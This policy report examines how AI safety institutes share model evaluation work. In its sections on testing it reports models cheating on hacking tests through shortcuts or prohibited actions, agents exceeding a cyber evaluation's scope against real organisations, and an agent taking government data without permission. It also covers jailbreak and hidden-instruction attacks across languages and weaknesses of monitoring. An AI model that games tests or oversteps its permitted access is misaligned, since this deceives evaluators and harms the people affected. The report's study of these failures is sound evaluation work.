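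Another group, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours on the same product and found three partial vulnerabilities. According to VentureBeat, it also criticized the safeguards for relying heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools. Little else might stop an attacker who got around the monitoring. The British institute meanwhile worked on the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI lent it non-public prototypes for this work. These teams mostly extended one another's work, so a flaw found by one does not show that the others had been careless.

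In early summer 2025, two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also agreed to run their in-house tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. The researchers switched off some of the safeguards around the models and tested, among other things, whether a model flattered users, protected itself or helped with misuse. OpenAI (2025) published its own findings on the same day.

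No model in the exercise seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 did best, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The exercise is good evidence that a rival's tests can expose a weakness. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had missed one, because OpenAI had already tested and released these models and may have known about the problem.

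These cases are good evidence for having someone other than the developer test a model, but much weaker evidence for having ten governments do it, because in none of them did one government institute catch a danger that another had missed.

### How independent two institutes are

The benefit of a second institute depends on how many flaws it shares with the first. Nobody has measured this, so the 10% in the calculation could be far too low. CAISI ran its version of the Chrome benchmark on Inspect, a free testing tool that AISI built. The two institutes' agreement on GLM-5.2 therefore protects well against badly chosen tasks but less well against a fault in Inspect.

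A model that cheats on a test can mislead several evaluators at once. In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find hidden text in a simulated environment. All five leading models in one study tried to get it through shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An institute that checks only whether the model found the text would count a successful cheat as hacking skill and overlook the cheating, which may be the more worrying finding. A second institute with the same scoring rule would make the same mistakes.

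Limits on computing power can have a similar effect. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so two institutes with the same low limit would both underestimate a model. In its study of open models, AISI reran the short-task tests with a limit 20 times as high and a larger set of tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. A low limit may therefore distort comparisons between models less than it distorts estimates of what a model can do.

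Institutes can also give up independent testing for speed. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together and published the result a week after its release. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Both institutes published these numbers, but they came from a single joint test, and neither institute published a separate one for comparison.

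The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the Chrome benchmark. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for the same model and benchmark, with a margin of 0.9 points. The institutes do not explain the difference. It is too small to change the ranking, since Kimi K3 scored 32%, but repeating the test separately could clear it up.

### What a second test costs

In the invented example, if B uses its one cyber test to recheck A's work, the two institutes complete 12 different cyber tests and one recheck. If B specializes instead, they complete 16 different tests and no recheck, so having B do the recheck means giving up four new tests. A could do it in 2 team-weeks and give up only one new test, but it would bring the same tools and habits as before. Giving up four tests may be justified when the question is whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but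 it is too much for most models and most questions.

Each additional round of the same kind of testing also improves precision by less than the one before. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 39.3% on its 285 hacking puzzles, with a margin of 2.9 points. That margin matches the usual standard error of a percentage, the square root of 0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 285. If a second institute added 285 new puzzles of the same kind, the margin would fall to 2.0 points. A third institute would reduce it to 1.7 and a fourth to 1.4. Rerunning the original puzzles would help less, because part of the uncertainty comes from which puzzles are in the set. AISI has released a tool that applies this logic within a single test. It keeps running tasks where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

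Some tests are also dangerous to run. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's incident report described sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organizations. This happened even at the best-funded institute in the Network, and if all ten members ran the same hacking tests, an agent could escape from any of ten places.

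A smaller institute can do part of the checking without running the model, by reading the logs of another institute's test and looking for cheating, faulty runs or conclusions the logs don't support. AISI has released a free tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Reading logs cannot reveal dangers the test didn't cover, but it should take B much less than 12 team-weeks and would keep some of B's staff familiar with cyber testing.

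## What happened when members divided testing by language and type of risk?

Members of the Network have tried dividing the work in joint testing exercises, in which several of them test the same models under a shared plan and compare results. The table outlines the first three exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK, Japan |
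| Members taking part | Three ran tests, others advised | All except the US | All except the US |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two agents for fraud and data leaks, two others for hacking |
| Tests | Math, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language, 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
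| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | One automated judge and native speakers | Two automated judges and native speakers; for hacking, whether the agent found a hidden text |

### Three teams and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer, so a model that answers those has made something up. MMMLU contains general knowledge questions in fourteen languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, members knew the math and reading tests were probably too easy for the model, but they mainly wanted to see how well several teams could run the same test.

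The first math scores were more than 5 percentage points apart, although all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let the model write. After corrections raised Singapore's score, the three results ranged from 94.8% to 96.4%.

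The teams deliberately set up the reading test differently for the same model. The American team asked the model to reason and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The Singaporean team gave it four examples and basic instructions, and it scored 77.5. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The gap of more than 9 points came from these differences in set-up, so a similar gap between two languages could too.

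The US institute ran the test in fourteen languages by itself. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute wrote its reasoning examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

Native speakers took part in the second exercise. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* summarized it in February 2025, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. A parallel strand covered cybersecurity, and the Korea AI Safety Institute lists Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, among the benchmarks.

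Singapore's institute ran the main tests in all ten languages. The other members translated prompts and reviewed answers. Canada covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, Australia covered Mandarin, Kenya covered Swahili, and France, Japan and South Korea each covered their own language. Singapore also did this work for Malay. Australia had no institute a few months earlier, but it could draw on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

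The full set had 699 prompts, and members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in total. The set included 251 jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 prompts concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A third model labeled each answer acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. Native speakers then labeled the same answers, and their labels overrode the model's where the two differed.

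Averaged across the languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. On privacy, some languages did better than English, the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

The differences between English and other languages were much larger for jailbreaks. In Japan's own runs, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. South Korea's team examined 127 cases in which the Korean and English answers differed in content. The attack had worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. In French, both models did 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks than in English, but the average gap across all prompts was about 1 point.

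Canada's team did not translate the jailbreaks, which were the hardest prompts, into Cantonese or Farsi. It found both models reasonably safe in Cantonese, but without those prompts the result is weak evidence of how Cantonese compares with Japanese or Korean.

The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and to another 42% in Mandarin. For Telugu, one model answered in English more than 75% of the time. These answers still matter for safety because a user who can read English could follow harmful instructions in either language.

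### What a native-speaking team does

The team starts by translating the prompts or correcting a machine translation. Canada's Cantonese translator had to rewrite a lot of the machine's output because it kept slipping into Mandarin. Errors can also accumulate. The Telugu team worked partly from an English version of prompts first written in Japanese, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu.

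A translation can be correct word for word and still change the test. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "to copy". Forging suggests a crime, while someone might copy handwriting for practice. A model that refuses the English request but helps with the Malay one has answered a more innocent question, so its safeguards may look weaker in Malay even if they aren't. A Malay speaker can notice this and choose a verb that keeps the criminal intent. Singapore's team suggested that members agree in advance on a list of such words, so that their connotations match across languages.

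Some prompts need new local references as well as better wording. In the third exercise, Singapore's Hindi team replaced the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa with Airtel and Airtel Money, which Indian users would know.

After the model answers, the team decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Both judgments depend on local customs and law. In Farsi, models often explained a problem or offered a legal alternative without saying no, possibly because a flat refusal can seem impolite. One prompt on intellectual property involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's Cantonese reviewer noted that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping a user there would have been harmless.

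A native speaker may also notice a small detail that makes a mostly safe answer unsafe. When a prompt asked what to do about a neighbor who was making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised avoiding contact and reporting him. The Farsi answer was similar in many ways but recommended talking to him directly. In 21 of 496 pairs, Canada's team found that the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not.

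### How often the automated judge was wrong

The team then compares its labels with the automated judge's. In the second exercise, the team and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. For the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% or less. The French figure may overstate the problem, because France's team reported only 3% disagreement on whether answers were acceptable and about 8% on whether they were refusals.

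A low rate of disagreement can hide a serious weakness. Japan's team published its labels for 800 answers (400 from each model) to the prompts on privacy, intellectual property and crime. The table shows totals for both models combined.

| | Humans: acceptable | Humans: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 689 | 59 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 52 |

The judge and the humans disagreed on 59 of 800 answers, or about 7%. In all 59 cases, the judge accepted an answer that the humans found unacceptable. The humans found only 111 unacceptable answers in total, so the judge missed 53% of them. An institute could therefore trust this judge's rejections, but would miss about half of the unacceptable Japanese answers if it relied on the judge alone. The true miss rate could be higher, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts and may have been swayed by them.

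Most often, the judge accepted a harmful answer because it opened with a warning. One model gave advice on running a DNA test on a named person's hair and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted this, while the human reviewer thought the details encouraged the user to go ahead. In another test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied in French that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012". The judge counted this as keeping the secret.

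Someone who knew no Japanese or French could have caught both of these mistakes by reading a good translation. Catching other mistakes requires knowing the language. The judge overlooked a Swahili refusal that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't". It also gave different verdicts on the same story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition, depending on whether the story was in English with a Western name or in Farsi with an Afghan name.

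Other researchers also distrust automated judges across languages. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), a study of safeguards against misgendering, used GPT-4o and three native speakers per language to evaluate outputs. The Network's exercise had only one reviewer each for Telugu and Farsi. South Korea had four, who often disagreed. One reviewer can catch an obvious failure, but one person's labels don't show how many borderline answers other speakers would judge differently.

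### Agents that handle money and private data

The third exercise tested AI agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced it on 17 July, while members were meeting in Vancouver. This time members also divided the work by type of risk. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those on hacking. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a lead.

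*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both strands. In the strand on fraud and leaks, each agent received a task and a choice of simulated tools, such as ones for reading a file or sending money. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent opened contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless but easy to handle badly. For instance, an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

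An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks, did not act on the hidden instructions, and either completed the risky tasks safely or asked for clarification. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure. Members translated the 156 tasks and about 1,000 tools into eight languages, and each agent did every task once. Kenya also wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

The table shows overall pass rates for the languages whose teams reported them for both agents. The English figures come from Canada's analysis.

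| Language | Larger, closed model | Smaller, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Swahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |

Across all nine languages, the larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The larger model did best in English. The smaller one did better in French, and slightly better in Hindi, than in English, so the exercise does not show that English is always safest. Both did much worse than the chat models in the second exercise, but passing was also harder. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

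The automated judges did worse as well. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in the second exercise, so a judge that works for chat in a language may still be unreliable for agents in that language.

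The automated judges were also too lenient on some tasks and too strict on others. For English tasks from malicious users, Japan's human reviewers passed one agent 49% of the time, while an automated judge passed it 66% of the time. For tasks with hidden instructions, the reviewers passed the same agent 66% of the time and the judge passed it 26% of the time. Some of these errors would cancel out in the overall pass rate, so an institute that looked only at that rate would underestimate them.

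### Hacking tests with different settings

In the hacking strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same tests on two open models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyze the results. Agents running on these models had ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. For each task, they had to find a hidden text by breaking into a simulated system or solving a puzzle.

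Each of the three members that ran the tests then changed different settings to see how much they mattered. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks but only about 11% of the Cybench ones. Changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on success in the main statistical analysis. When an agent lost access to the tool for running Python code, it often ran Python through another tool. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. Both limits were generous for the models tested, and a stronger model might benefit more from the higher one.

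Reading the logs revealed faults that were not visible in the scores. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some of these tasks were still solvable, but an institute that relied on the scores alone could underestimate both models.

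This division of work was easier to manage than a division by language. Members can check whether an agent found the hidden text without having to agree on what counts as polite or harmful. The exercise is still weak evidence for full specialization by risk, because no member gave up a subject and relied on the others for it.

### Whether the results could be combined

Members successfully combined their observations. Several teams independently found that models warned a user and then helped anyway, and that automated judges missed this. A developer can act on such a finding without knowing exactly how often the behavior occurs.

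The scores are harder to combine. In the third exercise, the larger model's overall pass rate in English is 57% in Canada's chapter, 60% in France's and 59.5% in South Korea's. Seah and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the teams may have treated unclassifiable cases differently. The 3-point difference is small, but it is half the gap between English and French in the table.

The results differed more on the 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions. Kenya's team found that one agent passed all 13 in Swahili. In Japan's results, neither agent passed more than 4 in English or 3 in Japanese. This may be because the agents behaved differently or because the reviewers applied the criteria differently. To find out, Kenya and Japan could each relabel some of the other's answers in translation.

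Some of the differences in scores could also be due to chance. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. If results in two languages are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so it must reach roughly 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The larger model's 6-point gap between English and French could therefore be due to chance, but its gap of 17 points or more between English and Korean is unlikely to be.

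South Korea's team made a better comparison by matching each task with its translation. An agent failed the Korean version of 50 of the 112 tasks it passed in English, but passed the Korean version of only 9 of the 127 it failed in English. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but stricter labeling of the Korean answers could explain part of it. The team also noticed that the agents asked for clarification more often in English.

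Fixed scoring rules can also make results differ between languages. In one Korean jailbreak test, the scoring did not treat "4ever" as equivalent to "F0r3v3r". The first exercise had shown that shared code and logs help members find such problems, but members would have to agree on common scoring rules before testing.

### For and against language niches

Language testing is one of the more promising specialties for a small institute, because the work can begin on open-weight models, without pre-deployment access. The jailbreak results in Japanese and Korean suggest that a developer who tested only in English would badly underestimate how easily some models can be tricked. Software also can't easily replace native speakers yet, at least if the automated judges in these exercises are typical.

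The exercises also show that members can test in languages other than their official ones. Canada covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and Singapore covered Hindi in the third exercise. A rich institute in a country with many immigrants could hire speakers of most major languages. Kenya would then have a comparative advantage in Swahili only if its staff also knew things like how people in East Africa use mobile payments or which information they consider private. The Cantonese team's experience suggests that such local knowledge matters. The team translated prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer made sense as tests.

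A member that specialized in a language would also do only part of the work. Singapore ran the main tests in both exercises and sent the answers out for review. The other members didn't have to run every model themselves, but they depended on Singapore's choice of models, settings and prompts, and may have gained less from the work than Singapore did.

Many findings were also the same in every language. If a model gives a warning and then harmful instructions in English, French and Telugu, the developer may need to fix the problem only once. Members could save money by testing a small sample in every language first and doing a full study only where the results differ from English. Jailbreaks would need a larger sample than other prompts because their results differed most between languages.

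### Will the niche last?

Specializing in a language would be much less valuable if models became equally safe in every language. The two exercises can't show whether this is happening, because they tested different models on different tasks. The second exercise's percentages are also a poor guide to the leading models of 2026, because Mistral Large and Gemma 2 date from 2024.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that safety training can be less effective when users write in other languages, especially ones with little training data, or mix languages in one prompt. Developers have no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness in their own products, but the Forum cites the Network's joint testing as an example, so its warning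 is only partly independent of these exercises.

Greater skill in a language could even make a model more dangerous in it. When a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction, both agents acted more safely in Farsi than in English. But their tools failed more often in Farsi and they left many harmful tasks half finished, so Canada's team thought they were worse at following such instructions in that language. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it, presumably unless their safeguards improve too. Similarly, the French team saw a model pass a jailbreak test only because it decoded the user's secret message wrongly.

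The larger agent's results also suggest that better models may not close the gap soon. It was safer than the smaller agent in every language, but its pass rate in English was 11 points above its average across languages, compared with about 1 point for the smaller agent. This may be because developers improve safety in English first and the benefits reach other languages later, but two models are too few to establish this.

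On the other hand, developers may be able to fix part of the problem by adding a small model that screens prompts for harm. Canada's team ran the Farsi tasks through one such model, Granite Guardian, which flagged all of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those on sensitive information. A filter like this could catch many malicious requests before they reached the main model. But many of the tasks on sensitive information came from harmless users, so a filter that flagged nearly all of them might also block a lot of legitimate work.

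A member considering specializing in a language can check every year whether doing so is still worthwhile. Singapore's institute made the prompts from the second exercise public, so the member could run them on new models and have native speakers compare the answers with the English ones. The member should also write new prompts and keep them private. If the gap between the languages stayed small on both sets for a few years, it could spend less time on translated prompts and more on local scams, laws and payment systems, which a model may still misunderstand even when its grammar is perfect.

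## Can members specialize in sectors, standards or research funding?

Members planned the language tests together, but their work on standards, research funding and particular industries has mostly grown out of each country's own agencies, budgets and politics.

### Why a model can pass a test and fail in a hospital

An institute usually tests a model by itself or with a few simulated tools. A hospital, bank or farm advice service uses the model as part of a larger system, along with software, records and the people who act on its answers. A fault in any of these can make a good model dangerous.

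Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest medicines. In a test, the model receives a full description of each patient, but in the hospital, the software passes on only the most recent notes, which leave out an old allergy. The model suggests a medicine that is reasonable given those notes, and a tired doctor approves it even though the patient is allergic to it. At a bank, an agent that reads invoices and sends payments could follow an instruction a criminal has hidden in an invoice. A farm advice service could give the right dose for a pesticide that local shops don't sell, and a farmer could then use the same dose of a stronger one.

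In one real case, the weak point was an old government website. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent took information without permission from an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* adds that the agent reached both public and non-public files, and that the government has since ordered a check of its systems for settings that AI agents could exploit. A test in a simulated network might have shown that the agent would go beyond its task, but it could not have shown that the agent could get into this portal.

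An institute that specialized in a sector would therefore have to test whole systems, which Singapore's institute discussed in its 2026 paper. The specialized institute would first ask doctors or loan officers which mistakes matter most. Then it would run realistic cases through the software and records they use, and watch whether they notice wrong answers. It would also need a partner with the power to act, because most institutes cannot order a hospital to switch a system off.

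Other members would probably gain more from a sector specialist's methods than from its test results. The results of a hacking test hold in every country, but sector results are harder for other members to use. If an institute in Tokyo found that a hospital's system overlooked allergies, a hospital in Ottawa with different software would learn little about its own system. It could still reuse the Japanese test cases and the list of mistakes that doctors worried about.

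### Sector work in India, Australia and Canada

One proposal for sector work comes from India, which does not belong to the Network, unlike Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, Chaudhuri (2024) imagined an institute with laboratories for people building AI for agriculture, water or health. It could be part of a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans. They would get cheap computing power and could adapt open-source language models with data from India and countries with similar conditions.

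The design responds to a domestic argument. Supporters of an Indian institute told Chaudhuri that it could give the Global South more influence over global norms. Skeptics saw a new bureaucracy in a field where several ministries already had their own views on regulation, and asked whether India was considering one only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri proposed leaving regulation to the ministries and making the institute useful to people who build things. Negotiators in an earlier international partnership had also told him that access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety, which they saw as the main focus of Britain and the US.

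Chaudhuri calls the essay "a set of loose thoughts". It is mostly a plan for developing applications and explains little about how to test them. The laboratories would give testers real systems and local data, which most institutes lack. But the same institution would then help build an application and judge its safety, so it would need a testing team independent of the builders. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* said the government would probably put the institute inside its existing IndiaAI Mission, under a pillar for safe and trusted AI.

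Australia leaves sectors to the regulators that already oversee them. In his 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, assigned AI in medical devices, worker surveillance and automated welfare decisions to ordinary consumer protection and regulation. The new Australian institute focuses on advanced models and advises the regulators. One of its four teams handles regulators' requests and tracks their responses to the risks it reports, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law.

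This is specialization inside one country, and it is close to what Araujo and colleagues recommended. It uses what a medicines regulator already knows about hospitals, and it depends on the regulator recognizing when a problem comes from the model and asking the institute for help.

Canada has used research funding to enter one sector, the courts. In November 2025, CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, started a project on AI-generated evidence (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). The research team has C$700,000 over two years to develop and implement ways to protect courts from it. Judges have to decide whether a recording is genuine regardless of which model might have produced it, so the team can do much of its work without access to new models.

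The same is true of most sector work, because hospitals and banks mainly use models that are already on the market. The specialist would still need staff who could run a model, read its logs and notice when an automated judge had missed a harmful answer. These skills are part of an institute's core capacity, the minimum it needs in-house to check and use other institutes' findings. The specialist would have to repeat its tests when a supplier replaced the model in a hospital's software. A larger institute's results on the new model could help the specialist decide where to start.

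### How a test method becomes a standard

A standard for AI testing often begins with a problem in testing. In the first joint exercise, three institutes got different math scores from the same model, partly because their software extracted the final answer in different ways. Testers can avoid this confusion by publishing their answer-extraction code. Once several teams agree on a solution like this, they can recommend it in a voluntary guideline.

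The Network reached this stage in July 2026 with its best-practice document. Britain had taken the lead in April, when Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told reporters that the UK would publish best practice on evaluating models at the July meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute after it tested Anthropic's Mythos. So the UK's influence over the guideline came partly from its access to a model that most members could not test.

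A formal standard takes longer because a body such as the International Organization for Standardization sets up a committee, sends drafts to national delegations and puts the final text to a vote. The text has to be precise enough for an outsider to check whether a laboratory followed it. A guideline can tell evaluators to explain how they extracted the answers, but a standard has to list what the explanation must contain. A government can then require the standard in a law or a purchasing contract.

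Countries with different guidelines can compare them in a crosswalk, a table that matches each recommendation in one document with the closest one in the other. A company that already follows the first document can see what else it has to do to follow the second. An institute could write a crosswalk without testing any models. But similar wording can refer to different practices. Two guidelines might both require red-teaming, even though one requires only an afternoon's work by the developer's staff and the other requires several weeks' work by outside specialists.

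The US is well placed to specialize in standards because its institute belongs to NIST, the national standards agency. In 2024, NIST created a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations to contribute to standards for measuring AI safety. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is hard to tell what the members produced.

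In 2026, NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six task groups:

- testing and evaluation
- evaluation science and measurement
- risks and impacts
- bias and limitations of generative tools
- documentation cards
- chemical and biological security

The change followed a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. American politics therefore determined the consortium's direction, though other countries may use the methods it develops. FedScoop reported that NIST also planned to admit new members with relevant technical skills on a "first-come, first-served" basis. This rule is simple to administer, but it does nothing to ensure a balance between companies that sell models and researchers who test them.

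In November 2026, Australia proposed putting standards into law. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) would have to manage serious risks, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would enforce these duties with penalties, and the Australian institute would give it technical expertise. The proposal followed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI disclosed three months after it happened.

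These "standards" are legal duties, and they would work better with technical specifications to support them. A company could comply with a law that requires independent evaluation while giving evaluators only two days with a weaker version of its model. A technical standard could specify how long evaluators need, which version they must see and which records the company must keep.

An institute could edit drafts, define terms and organize meetings on such a standard without much testing skill. It would need more testing experience to know which details the standard should specify, such as the answer format in CAISI's math tests. A small team could gain this experience on open-weight models. Rules for testing unreleased models are harder to write without pre-deployment access, because the writers have to know what developers can realistically provide and what they tend to resist.

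### Who pays for safety research

A member can also contribute by paying researchers elsewhere. It has to choose the questions, judge the applications and make sure the researchers have the models and computing power they need. The table lists four commitments by members and their partners.

| Program | Amount | Subject | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's AI safety program | C$27 million; C$2.4 million awarded in 2025 | AI safety in general | Mainly the Canadian government |
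| Cyber research at the Canadian institute | C$2 million | AI-enabled attacks and defenses | Canadian government |
| Alignment Project | More than £15 million | Making AI behave as intended | A British-led coalition |
| San Francisco announcement | More than $11 million | AI-generated content | The US, South Korea, Australia and philanthropic organizations |

Canada has made research funding a central part of its institute's work. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the institute has two research streams. The government directs the projects in one, and CIFAR funds Canadian and international experts who propose their own projects in the other. CIFAR steers the second stream with Canada's national AI institutes. If that stream's C$27 million came out of the institute's original C$50 million, more than half of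 the budget went to research that officials do not direct.

In June 2025, CIFAR announced its first ten grants, worth C$100,000 each for one year, as Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Each grant could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. In November, CIFAR added the project on evidence in court and another on AI systems' bias against dialects, with C$700,000 each. The grants for all twelve projects add up to C$2.4 million, the total that Davidson (2026) gave in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*.

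CIFAR published a review of the program's first year in January 2026, too early to judge the research fairly because most of the grants had started only about seven months before. The choice of subjects is easier to assess. CIFAR says a later group of eight projects includes work on Indigenous peoples' control over their data, the certification of AI for professional roles, and persuasive bias in democratic processes. Few of these subjects overlap with the British institute's tests for hacking and biological risks, so Canada is funding work that the largest institute mostly leaves out.

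However, Canada's priorities may be moving closer to Britain's. On 3 December 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million for the Canadian institute to study AI-enabled cyberattacks and the security of AI agents. The announcement came days after an attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organizations, Global News reported in *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The funding nearly equals the total of CIFAR's awards in 2025. A government that has just suffered an attack will want its own experts on the subject, even if a partner already has more of them.

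The Canadian institute's role grew out of the country's existing strength in AI research. Canada has three national AI research institutes and several of the field's best-known scientists. Régis, a co-director of CIFAR's program, worried that governments were losing interest in safety but thought Canada could use its research strength as soft power, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. The federal AI strategy of June 2026 promised the Canadian institute C$50 million, BetaKit reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. That equals the institute's original five-year budget, so Canada seems willing to keep paying for the role.

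Even so, Canada shares this niche with Britain. In July 2025, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. At that year's exchange rates, this roughly equaled the Canadian government's whole contribution to CIFAR's program. The Canadian institute and CIFAR joined as partners, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities and public bodies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

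The British institute leads the project, with guidance from an advisory board that includes the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Yoshua Bengio. Company money makes the fund larger, but the institute also tests Anthropic's models. Researchers whose findings might embarrass Anthropic need to know that the company cannot influence who gets a grant.

Funding for research on AI-generated content was part of the Network's launch in November 2024, and NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists it among the main results. The US, South Korea and Australia contributed along with philanthropic organizations, according to SIIA, a software industry association. The research was to include ways of detecting such content. The US had put the subject on the agenda. NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content A Call to Action*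 describes it as a priority of the American institute and links it to a 2023 White House order.

A joint announcement of this kind can cover very different arrangements. If each donor chooses its own projects, several may pay for similar detectors while nobody studies how courts or newspapers would use them. A shared list of funded projects would help donors avoid this and would cost much less than a common fund with its own staff.

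Australia and Canada later led the Network's work on AI-generated content, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia did this before it had an institute, so a member can lead on a subject without one, at least when the subject does not require early access to models.

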